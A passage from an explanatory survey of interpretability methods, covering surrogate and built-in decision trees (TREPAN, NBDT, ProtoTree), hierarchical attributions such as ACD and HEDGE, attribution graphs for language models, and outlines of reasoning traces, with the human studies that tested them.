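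Speed doesn't make the tree readable, though, because every question in it uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, and a path has one question for every hidden unit. In the largest network Monke and colleagues explained, a single path would contain 96 such sums. They concede that the tree's interpretability "remains theoretical in nature" unless something simplifies it, and they use it to calculate how much each input contributed. The exact tree is as faithful as a surrogate can be, but it mostly repeats the network's weights, which the reader already couldn't understand.

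Converting a decision tree into a network is much easier than the reverse. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system that turns a tree written by a user into an exactly equivalent network, but its conversion from network to tree is only approximate.

### Fidelity against size

State and colleagues consider decision trees intelligible "unless their size is large", but reasoning about a network through a surrogate tree also requires high fidelity, and it is hard to make a tree both small and faithful. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that some networks might need very large trees, but they imposed the limit of 15 questions to keep the trees comprehensible, even if that lowered fidelity. Experiments described later examine how many questions people can cope with.

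Both TREPAN and the soft tree get more fidelity out of a small tree by making each question more complex, so a fair measure of the tree's size has to include the complexity of its questions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters on one path of the soft tree contain over 6,000 weights. People can view a filter as a picture, which helps a great deal with digits but wouldn't help with a loan application.

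Surrogates that aren't trees run into the same conflict. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a baseline called the analyst each produced formulas to imitate 32 clinical models. The language model's formulas were closer to the original in 28 cases, but they had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's. Neural networks were the hardest to match, though the researchers had expected tree-based models to be.

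Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, used a single decision tree to approximate a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote). The forest diagnosed severe depression from the answers to an 88-question screening test. The single tree asks a patient at most five questions and agrees with the forest 90% of the time. A psychiatrist could use it for a quick first check, but it is weaker as an explanation of the forest because the two disagree on one patient in ten. Statistical tests at the nodes also showed that the forest contained real structure below the level where the tree stopped.

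Another way to keep a tree small is to fit it only to cases that resemble the one being explained, as LIMEtree does. An algorithm may also do better if it can use the network's internal values. Finding a good tree from examples or the network's outputs alone is computationally hard, but *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that is provably efficient when the internal values encode the paths of a suitable tree. This helps find a small tree where one exists, but many networks may not have one.

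### Trees that change when the data are resampled

Even a small tree with high fidelity may have a structure that depends on the particular sample used to build it. Tree-learning algorithms choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices. If two questions are nearly tied at the root, a slightly different sample can change which one is chosen, and everything below then changes too.

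Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a random forest on breast-cancer data and kept it fixed. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 new synthetic cases, labeled them with the forest, and fitted a tree of depth three. The most common tree, judged by which features it used at each node, appeared in only 11 runs. On a second data set, about lumps found by mammography, the most common tree appeared in 44. The leading features in the first data set included the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing, so near-ties are to be expected.

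The remedy is more synthetic cases. When the algorithm could keep adding cases, up to 100,000, until the winner was clear, the most common tree appeared in 94 and 100 of the runs. Deeper trees need even more cases. In the 2018 experiments, some questions in a five-level tree took about a million to settle, compared with TREPAN's minimum of 1,000. These experiments explained forests, but the near-ties arise from fitting the tree, so surrogates for neural networks should have the same weakness.

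Zhou and colleagues observe that whether this matters depends on what the tree is for. If a bank replaces its network with the tree, the tree explains the bank's decisions even if chance determined its shape. But if the tree is meant to help Ana understand the network, it's a serious problem that another run might have given her a different reason. Extra synthetic cases only address chance in fitting the tree. Retraining the network could still change the tree, and even a stable tree can be unfaithful to the network.

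### Language models

Neither approach transfers easily to language models. The exact conversion only works on piecewise-linear networks, and language models aren't piecewise-linear because they combine words by multiplying computed values together. Their size would also make the conversion difficult. TREPAN needs a list of features to test, which plain text doesn't provide.

Recent work avoids this problem by giving the language model a narrow task with a fixed list of inputs. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, build a tree for tabular data without training cases. They ask the language model where to split each feature and how probable each outcome is on either side, then use its estimates to choose the tree's questions. The trees are competitive with ones learned from data. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has the language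 model propose individual rules and uses statistics to arrange them into a tree, because asking for a whole tree at once often gives unstable results. The paper warns that the tree inherits the language model's biases and may be inaccurate on subjects the model knows little about.

Such trees record a language model's statements about a subject, which could differ from its decisions when it is given a case directly. A good score on the data therefore doesn't show that a tree is faithful to the model.

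*ConceptTree* (2026) applies trees to black-box control of robot arms in tasks such as making coffee. The trees branch on named concepts and are up to seven levels deep. A tree gives a shorter chain of reasons for each step than a weighted sum of the same concepts does, which makes it easier to find the step that went wrong.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) comes closer to imitating a language model's actual decisions. The language model supervises a running system, reading its reports and choosing how to recover from problems. A tree gradually takes over the routine cases. Each rule starts with few conditions, and whenever the language model's answer contradicts a rule, the algorithm adds a condition that separates the two cases. The tree acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If contradictions persist, those cases always go back to the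 language model. People can print and audit the tree, but it leaves out the decisions that don't fit a simple rule, which are probably the ones that most need explaining.

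## Networks that make their decisions through a tree

A surrogate tree can misrepresent the network it imitates. Some designs avoid this problem by building the tree into the network, so that the network reaches its answer by following a path to a leaf. Two designs from 2020 do this for images. Neural-backed decision trees sort an image into progressively narrower groups of classes, while ProtoTree looks for particular visual details. The reader can see the path in both designs, but a neural network still makes each decision along it.

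### Neural-backed decision trees

In most image classifiers, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer has a list of weights for each class. To score "cat", the final layer multiplies each feature by the matching cat weight and adds up the results, which gives the inner product of the two lists. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. *NBDT* (Wan et al., 2020) keeps the earlier layers and replaces this final calculation with a tree.

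The tree comes from the final layer's own weights. Classes with similar weights respond to similar features, so a clustering algorithm joins the most similar classes into groups, then joins the groups, until only the root is left. A group's weights are the average of the weights of its classes. A toy network with three features and four classes might give:

| Class or group | Weights |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1, 0 |
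| Dog | 1, −1, 0 |
| Car | −1, 0, 1 |
| Truck | −1, 0, −1 |
| Cat or dog | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car or truck | −1, 0, 0 |

Suppose a blurry photo has the features 0.1, 0.1 and 1. At the root, the inner product is 0.1 for "cat or dog" and −0.1 for "car or truck". The standard softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 55% and 45%. In the same way, one of the nodes below gives 55% to cat and 45% to dog, and the other gives 88% to car and 12% to truck.

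Hard inference takes the likelier branch at every node, so it predicts "cat". Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the likeliest leaf. That gives cat 30%, dog 25%, car 40% and truck 5%, so it predicts "car", as the original final layer would have done. Soft inference tolerates errors high in the tree better, because a confident decision lower down can outweigh a near-tie at the root. But it makes the path a less complete explanation. The path to "car" starts down the less likely branch at the root, and car wins partly because cat and dog split the probability of the other branch, which the path doesn't show.

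Wan and colleagues also train the network further, with an extra penalty for the tree's mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, soft inference was 0.63 percentage points less accurate than the original network. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree lost far more accuracy on handwritten digits, but it classified the pixels directly, whereas this tree is applied after nearly all of the network's computation.

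The clustering algorithm doesn't name the groups. Wan and colleagues get names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind, by looking for the closest category that covers all the classes under a node. Such a name is only a guess about what the node responds to. A node above the cats and dogs might really be detecting fur, or living rooms. They therefore test each guess in four steps:

1. Propose a meaning for the node, such as "animal or vehicle".
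2. Collect images of classes that the network never saw in training, such as elephants.
3. Run them through the node.
4. Count how many go to the side that the name predicts, and try another name if the share is low.

A high score shows that the name predicts the node's behaviour on those images, but not that the node uses the features a person would associate with the name.

### What people did with the explanations

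Wan and colleagues compared their paths with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to a prediction. In one survey, people saw three images and tried to pick out the one the model had misclassified, without seeing its final answer. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with the heatmaps. Guessing would have succeeded in about 200, so the tree helped a little, and most of the difference comes from how badly people did with the heatmaps.

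Another survey showed people images too blurred to recognise, along with conflicting predictions from the tree and an ordinary network. People followed the tree in 312 of 600 responses, although it was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but it looks more like over-trust, since at least about 130 of those responses must have followed a wrong prediction.

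When people chose directly between the two kinds of explanation, 65.9% preferred the tree. The tree was more persuasive when the prediction was wrong, with 73.5% preferring it on misclassified images.

### ProtoTree

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents a decision tree used mainly to tell apart 200 species of bird. Each node checks, roughly, whether the photo contains something like a prototype, which is a small patch from a training photo.

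A network first turns the photo into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by 256 numbers. The prototype is also a list of 256 numbers. The node measures the distance from the prototype to each of the 49 patches and keeps the smallest, d. The similarity, e^−d, is the probability of taking the "present" branch. It is 0.82 for a distance of 0.2 and 0.14 for a distance of 2.

During training, every photo goes down every branch to some degree, as in soft inference. The algorithm learns the prototypes, the leaves and the network together. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training photos, so the picture shown in the tree is the patch that the node uses for comparison. A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes, and pruning the leaves that favour no species cuts this to about 202.

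To explain a single photo, the program can follow the branch with a probability above 0.5 at each node. This greedy path gives the same answer as the soft tree 98.7% of the time, and choosing the most probable leaf instead raises the agreement to 99.9%. A path has about eight questions on average and at most nine.

For one photo of a white-breasted nuthatch, the greedy path includes five prototypes that the tree finds in the image:

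- a dark tail
- an eye that stands out from its surroundings
- sky in the background
- a white chest
- a blue-grey wing

The path correctly ends at the leaf for the white-breasted nuthatch. Four of these reasons are about the bird, but the one about the sky comes from a pattern in the training photos. Another node checks for a green leaf in the photo to separate grey catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photos usually have sky or water behind them. Exposing this reliance on the background is a real advantage of the design. A surrogate tree limited to a list of bird features could give the same answers without revealing that the background mattered.

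The tree is 82.2% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the best opaque model that Nauta and colleagues list for images of that size. Averaging five trees raises accuracy to 87.2%, but an explanation can then include up to 45 questions.

The descriptions in the list above are human interpretations of the patches. The node holds only 256 numbers, and a patch of white chest could match because of its colour, its texture or the edge of a wing. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why the model rates two patches as similar. They also find that prototypes near the root are sometimes less meaningful than those near the leaves, which is a drawback because every photo passes through the root.

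### Testing ProtoTree on people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies, each with 50 participants, of four kinds of visual explanation. Three of the studies were about ProtoTree. The participants were crowd workers who knew little about machine learning. The display left out species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than on what they knew about birds.

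In the agreement task, each person saw ten photos, each with the model's prediction and its explanation. The model had classified half of the photos correctly. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photo and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the incorrect ones, so the explanations were fairly convincing, but almost equally so whether the model was right or wrong.

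Rating every prototype separately ignores the order of the tree, so Kim and colleagues ran another version in which people picked the first step they disagreed with. People's accuracy in this version was 52.8%. The researchers could not distinguish people's performance from a coin toss in either version.

In the distinction task, the display showed the model's decisions only up to the last two nodes, because pilot participants had found the full tree overwhelming. Participants made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present, which led them to one of four species. The model had classified all ten photos correctly, so the right choice was always the model's own. Participants made that choice 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the two questions were equally hard and independent, participants agreed with the model on about 58% of individual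 questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The similarity ratings suggest that this happened because people judged similarity differently from the model. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People did seem to use the explanations as intended, since they gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of predictions they accepted than to those of predictions they rejected. They also understood trees, judging the result correctly 86.5% of the time on a simple tree for classifying fruit.

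Participants didn't notice how badly they were doing. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports that they rated their own understanding at 3.5 on average after the tree-based agreement task, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". The average fell to 3.2 when they learned their scores. Although the explanations had barely helped them, people in the ProtoTree studies still wanted an unexplained model to be more accurate before they would switch to it, by about 4 to 5 percentage points for low-risk uses and 5 to 9 for high-risk ones.

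*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this test for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, hiding the model's similarity values and departing from the model's own procedure. The last objection is weaker for ProtoTree, because picking the first wrong step does follow the tree. Hiding the values matters more, because participants in these studies might sensibly have doubted a match if they had seen that it scored 0.51. Still, showing the values wouldn't make the model's measure of similarity any closer to a person's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that an ideal test would involve experts or the system's actual users.

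### What a real path is worth

Suppose the bank stopped using a surrogate and made its decisions with a tree like this: "Is income at least £40,000? If so, does the network classify the applicant as reliable?" Ana would meet the income threshold, be classified as unreliable and be refused. The explanation would be perfectly faithful, and she would know which answer led to the refusal, but she couldn't check that answer, dispute it or do anything to change it. Wan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that insight is harder to get when each decision in the tree is itself neural.

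The network's actual decision path is more useful to the people who maintain the system than a surrogate's path. When a ProtoTree misclassifies a bird, a developer can find the node that caused the error. Nauta and colleagues suggest that a person could then replace a bad prototype, such as the green leaf, with a better patch. Correcting a node in a surrogate would not change the network.

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) retrains an image network and then fits a tree of object parts to it. The retraining makes each filter in the top convolutional layer tend to respond to one part of an animal, such as the head. People then name the filters, or a program matches them to parts that people have labelled. For each image, the method calculates how much each filter contributed to the score. The tree starts with one leaf per training image, and the method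 repeatedly merges images with similar contributions, so that the upper nodes describe common patterns. For example, the network might recognise standing birds mainly by their heads and flying birds by their wings.

This tree explains an answer the network has already produced. The method goes down the tree by picking the node that best resembles the contributions it has just calculated. For one network trained on birds, the level under the root had five nodes, and the contributions there overlapped with the network's actual ones by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the hundredth level, there were 430 nodes and the overlap was 0.37. The part of the tree that people can read is therefore the least faithful, and Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation. ProtoTree has no such gap between the tree and the decision, but it has no names for its parts.

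### Questions in words

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use trees whose questions are written in words. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) has a language model write the tree and a person correct it. The tree for German traffic signs starts with "What's the sign's primary shape?" If the answer is a triangle, the next question is whether there is an exclamation mark inside. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, answers each question, and the answer determines which branch to follow.

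Anyone can follow such a path, but deciding through the tree makes the model less accurate. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested three vision-language models on four sets of images, and in all 12 combinations the tree was less accurate than asking the model directly. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 71% to 58% on traffic signs and from 92% to 35% on handwritten digits. These models are older, and newer ones may well lose less accuracy.

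Some of the loss came from replies that the program couldn't match to any of the permitted answers, and some came from models misreading the images. Mesabah and colleagues found that models answered the tree's questions more accurately from the class name alone than from the picture alone, by 10 to 14 percentage points on average. For example, a model can correctly state that an 8 has two loops and still miscount them in an image. One wrong answer rules out the correct class for good, so a model that gets 95% of its answers right will finish a path of eight questions without a mistake only 66% of the time. Questions that divide the classes more evenly keep a tree short, but they also tended to be slightly harder.

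The path through the tree shows how the model reaches its decision only because the program forces the model to follow it. Without the tree, GPT-4o usually recognises a digit, evidently by some method other than the tree's sequence of questions.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) return to the neural-backed design and give each node its own short list of phrases. They cluster the classes using CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a common space, and a language model names the groups. Each node measures how close the image is to each of its phrases, and a weighted sum of those values gives the probability of each branch.

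The short lists are meant to prevent leakage, in which a concept's score carries information unrelated to its meaning. A model with one long list for all classes might recognise cats partly through "body paint" or "doors". With enough phrases, even random ones can support high accuracy. Wang and Paschke's tree matches the accuracy of models with a single list while using fewer concepts for each prediction, and it can limit phrases about cars to the car branch. Having fewer irrelevant phrases makes the path more believable, but an opaque network still computes how close an image is to "white chest", much as it computes ProtoTree's similarity score.

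*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) classifies the same 200 bird species with a tree of questions about 112 concepts that people can understand. Some of the tree's leaves pass the photo to an ordinary network instead of naming a species. Any two photos that follow the same path to a species get the same answer, so once the concepts are known, the path fully explains the answer. The tree gives no explanation for the photos it passes on. Even when it names a species, a system of this kind normally needs a network to determine from the photo whether each concept is present.

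## Hierarchies of the words, image regions and internal features behind a decision

Building a tree into a network means changing the network, whereas a hierarchy of input parts leaves it alone.

Suppose a network that classifies film reviews gives "not very good" a score of −1.8, where numbers below zero mean a negative review. Most of that score comes from putting "not" in front of "very good", so it doesn't belong to any one word, but a method that scores words one at a time still has to assign it to individual words. Occlusion, for example, blanks out a word and measures how the network's score changes. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that blanking out "interesting" in "not interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score. Anyone reading the scores would think the network treats "interesting"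 as a negative word.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, found the same problem in real reviews. In "used to be my favorite", the existing methods they tried rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. In reviews where a long passage goes against the overall verdict, integrated gradients, a popular method, rated 87% of the positive passages as negative. Their own method, which scores a group of words as a unit, rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

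### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition for networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Singh and colleagues extended it to other networks, including those for images, and used its scores to build a hierarchy. They call the result agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD).

To score a group of words, ACD splits the value of every unit in the network into a sum of two parts, β from the group and γ from everything else. The group's score is β at the last layer. Each layer multiplies β and γ by its weights separately and divides its bias between them in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, β becomes ReLU(β), and γ becomes the rest of the unit's output.

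For example, a unit might receive 3 from "very good", −5 from "not" and a constant of 0.8. "Very good" gets three eighths of the constant, so β = 3.3 and γ = −4.5. The total is −1.2, so the ReLU outputs 0. After the ReLU, β is still 3.3, and γ is 0 − 3.3 = −3.3. "Very good" therefore gets credit for 3.3 even though the unit outputs 0. This lets a phrase keep a positive score inside a negative sentence, but the score partly reflects the effect the phrase would have had without "not".

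The hierarchy grows from single words upwards. Suppose the scores for our phrase are:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.5 |
| very | 0.2 |
| good | 1.5 |
| very good | 2.4 |
| not very good | −1.8 |

The three single words add up to 1.2, which would suggest a positive review. ACD builds the hierarchy as follows (this toy version ranks numbers by size and ignores their signs):

1. Rank the single words. "Good" has the largest score, so it enters the hierarchy first.
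2. Extend "good" by the word next to it. "Very good" scores 0.9 more than "good". That change is larger than the scores of the words still waiting (0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "very"), so "very good" enters next.
3. Extend it again. Adding "not" changes the score by 4.2, so "not very good" enters, and the process stops because every word is now in the hierarchy.

In longer texts, a hierarchy can build up several phrases separately before joining them, which helps to locate mistakes. Singh and colleagues show a negative review that a network classified as positive. The network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and the error appeared only where the two phrases joined.

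In a photo, the groups are patches of neighbouring pixels. One network recognised a hockey puck, but its score for "puck" rose clearly above the scores for other labels only when the patch containing the puck merged with one containing a player's skate. The network had evidently learned to associate skates with pucks, so it might do badly on a puck in a shop window.

### Testing ACD on students

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on 11 graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning class. In the first task, students saw explanations from two models and chose the model they thought was more accurate. The worse model was a copy of the better one with some weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on film reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on handwritten digits and from 42.8% to 32.3% on photos. Each question showed one prediction that only the better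 model got right and one that only the worse model got right, so students couldn't identify the better model by counting correct answers.

Each student answered 36 of these questions, divided equally among ACD and three other methods: occlusion, integrated gradients and contextual decomposition without the hierarchy. The last is the most useful comparison because it shows what the hierarchy adds. On film reviews, students beat guessing with both ACD and plain contextual decomposition, and the difference wasn't significant. On digits, all four methods did about equally well. On photos, students beat guessing only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods could have been chance (the p-values were between 0.07 and 0.15). So the hierarchy may help with complicated images, but 11 students are too few to be sure.

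In the second task, students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than all the others on film reviews and photos, with an average rank of 3.5 on photos, where 4 is best. On digits, it ranked significantly higher only than occlusion. Every prediction in this task was correct, so the rankings can't show whether ACD would also have made students trust wrong predictions.

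### HEDGE

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build the hierarchy from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the two sides interact least. To measure the interaction, it blanks out parts of the text and records the network's confidence f in its original answer:

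interaction = f(both sides) − f(left side only) − f(right side only) + f(neither)

If the two sides have independent effects, the result is zero. Suppose the network's confidence that the review is negative is 0.86 for "not very good", 0.62 for "not", 0.08 for "very good", 0.60 for "not very", 0.18 for "good" and 0.50 when everything is blank. The interaction across a cut after "not" is 0.86 − 0.62 − 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.66, and across a cut after "very" it is 0.58. HEDGE cuts after "very", where the interaction is weaker, leaving "not very" and "good". In the earlier example, ACD grouped "very good" together, with scores that fit these confidences. The shape of a hierarchy therefore depends on the method as well as the network.

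In longer texts, HEDGE averages the interaction over versions of the text with the neighbouring phrases present and blanked out. It scores each phrase by running it through the network alone. Chen and colleagues also tried merging from the bottom up with the same measure of interaction, but this worked less well. They attribute this to early errors building up through later merges.

In the human evaluation of HEDGE, nine crowd workers saw 100 film reviews. Each review came with the highest-scoring phrases from several methods, cut to at most five words, and the workers used each phrase to guess the network's answer. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME (which scores single words) and 68% with ACD. The workers never saw a hierarchy, so this tests only how well each method picks out a phrase.

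Even the 89% is less impressive than it looks, because the network classified 87% of reviews correctly. Someone who ignored the phrases and judged every review correctly would have matched it about 87% of the time. With BERT, a more powerful network that was right 97% of the time, HEDGE's phrases led workers to the network's answer only 75% of the time, so the workers would probably have done better by just reading the reviews.

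ACD and HEDGE can group only neighbouring words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, remove this restriction, so that "has a" can join "available" several words away. When they deleted or blanked out the words that their best version scored highest, the network's confidence fell by an average of 68.5 percentage points, compared with 54.7 for HEDGE and 62.5 for LIME, which builds no hierarchy. They didn't test their display on people, because they thought only a very large study would give reliable results.

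### Scores that depend on the neighbours

Jin and colleagues object that the scores in contextual decomposition and ACD depend on words outside the group. In the earlier example, "very good" got three eighths of the unit's constant because "not" contributed −5. If another word in that position contributed 1, "very good" would get three quarters of the constant, and its β would rise from 3.3 to 3.6. The effect is larger in the original contextual decomposition, which averages what the group adds with and without the rest of the sentence. If we ignore the constant, "very good" would score 1.5 at the same unit after "not" and 3 after the other word.

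This matters because a hierarchy is supposed to show the effect of joining two phrases, which is the score of the whole minus the scores of the parts. If the score of one part already includes some influence from the other, the result is wrong.

The remedy is to average over many possible neighbours. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", a small language model suggests other words that could surround it. The method then measures how much masking "very" changes the network's output in each version, and takes the average:

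score = average of [output with the phrase − output with the phrase masked]

Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples, each replacing the ten words nearest the phrase. One version of their method, sampling and occlusion, works with any network. Another applies the same idea to the split inside each layer.

On BERT, the scores from sampling and occlusion correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was, compared with 0.37 for ACD. This is mainly evidence that the scores are plausible, since faithful scores should differ from people's ratings wherever the network gets a phrase's sentiment wrong. People also ranked the sampling and occlusion explanations above ACD's for trust, but this too is mainly evidence of plausibility.

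The averaging also shows only what the network usually does with a phrase, which may differ from what it did in a particular sentence. Chen and colleagues keep the actual neighbours in HEDGE's measure of interaction because they think the interaction between two phrases depends closely on context. Averaging is better for finding out how the network treats "good" in general, but explaining why it classified a particular review as negative requires the actual words of that review.

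### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) group the internal parts of a language model in a similar way. They train a replacement, made of units called features, for some of the model's layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something that people can name. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the features active on one prompt and the lines show how strongly each feature affects the others and the output.

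One prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers group the three by hand into a supernode labelled "Digital". Other supernodes have labels such as "say DA_" and "say DAG". A reader can open a supernode to see its features and samples of text that activate each one. The supernodes don't form a strict tree, because one can feed several others.

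Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph first. They scale the connections into each node to add up to 1, multiply these shares along every path to the output, and add up the paths. If feature A supplies 60% of B's input and B supplies half of the output's, A has an influence of 30% through B. The graph keeps the most influential nodes, up to a chosen threshold. For another acronym, the results were:

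| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for, with influential nodes counting for more. At the default threshold, about 30% is unaccounted for. Some of that comes from pruned features, and the rest from error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. In a small test model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. Error nodes correct the output for the prompt being studied, but they don't explain it. When the researchers gave a model a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

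The graph also doesn't show why attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, links particular words. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The simplified diagrams of labelled groups leave out more, including parts the researchers consider necessary but boring, and nobody measured how much of the computation those diagrams cover.

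The groups affect the model's answers. When the researchers gave the model 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

### Labels written by language models

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that grouping the features in one graph by hand can take one to two hours. They instead give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to form the groups, which costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They tested this on 100 questions that require an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model being studied has to work out "Texas" before "Austin". The method found a group for the intermediate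 step in 97 cases, and suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by the prompt words that activate them and the outputs they promote. A language model then writes the labels.

Tests of whether these groups help human readers are hard to find. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense. Patel and colleagues use a language model as the reader. Given a description of a group, the model picked the one feature out of ten that belonged to it 67% of the time for groups made by hand and 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size.

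Arora and colleagues have a model predict a group's behaviour from its label, much as a person would in forward simulation. The model predicted which words activate a group about equally well from labels written by people and labels written by a language model. For effects on the output, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.81 with the model-written labels and 0.65 with the human-written ones. The model-written labels had an advantage because the method generates several and keeps the one that scores best on this kind of test.

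There is some evidence that even experts can misread the features. Ameisen and colleagues report making numerous mistakes when they labelled the addition features from samples of text. They thought one feature indicated that the sum ends in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find such mistakes because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. No such complete check exists for most of what a language model does, including deciding whether to refuse a request.

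## Outlines of a language model's written reasoning

Drawing an attribution graph takes special tools and access to the model's internals, whereas a reasoning trace is ordinary text. But few people would want to read a whole trace. Felder and colleagues cite a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that averages over 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on maths questions. OpenAI tells developers that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

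Much of that length is repetition. Felder and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in its trace refined or checked the answer. The figure was 88% for a history question that comes down to subtracting 1410 from 1422.

Traces also change direction. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions because the model kept correcting itself, branching off and revising earlier claims. The users also looked for errors in different places. One checked whether the plan was reasonable, another checked the key assumptions, and a third searched the repetitive passages, where the model seemed to be struggling.

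### What users get to see

Many users never see the full trace. Chen and colleagues surveyed what seven companies showed in March 2026 in their chat apps and developer interfaces (APIs). The table combines their survey with more recent documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Company | Chat app | Developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary, off by default on newer models |
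| OpenAI | Summary | Summary, on request |
| Google | Summary | Summary, on request |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns a model's raw reasoning trace. Developers instead get a summary written by a different model, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return even that only on request. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe similar arrangements, though Google's page covers models only up to Gemini 3.5. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that three models from Chinese companies, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, do return their reasoning text.

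Outsiders can therefore outline the full reasoning of some models but only a summary of the reasoning of the strongest ones. Felder and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 because it was one of the few models that showed their full reasoning.

### How ReTrace makes an outline

ReTrace, the system that Felder and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. Cut the trace at every line break and number the pieces.
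2. Give the numbered pieces to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorts them into phases and subphases. Each phase has to be an unbroken run of pieces.
3. Have the second model write a short summary of each phase and subphase.
4. Use the numbers to put the original lines back under the summaries.

Because of the last step, the bottom level is always DeepSeek-R1's exact wording. The second model controls only the grouping, the labels and the summaries.

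The labels come from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which found that the traces nearly always follow the same order. The model defines the problem, works out a first solution, usually checks and refines it, and then gives a final answer. These four phases have twelve possible subphases, many with telltale phrases. "Wait" suggests pausing to rethink, and "Alternatively" suggests trying another approach.

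Felder and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? Shortened, the outline looks like this:

- Problem definition: works out the three amounts, $50, $15 and $30
- Initial solution: adds them up to $95, so Betty is $5 short
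  - Decomposition and execution: adds up the money
  - First answer: subtracts $95 from $100
- Refinement and verification: confirms the answer in several ways
  - Pausing to rethink: "Let me double-check."
  - Correction: recalculates each amount
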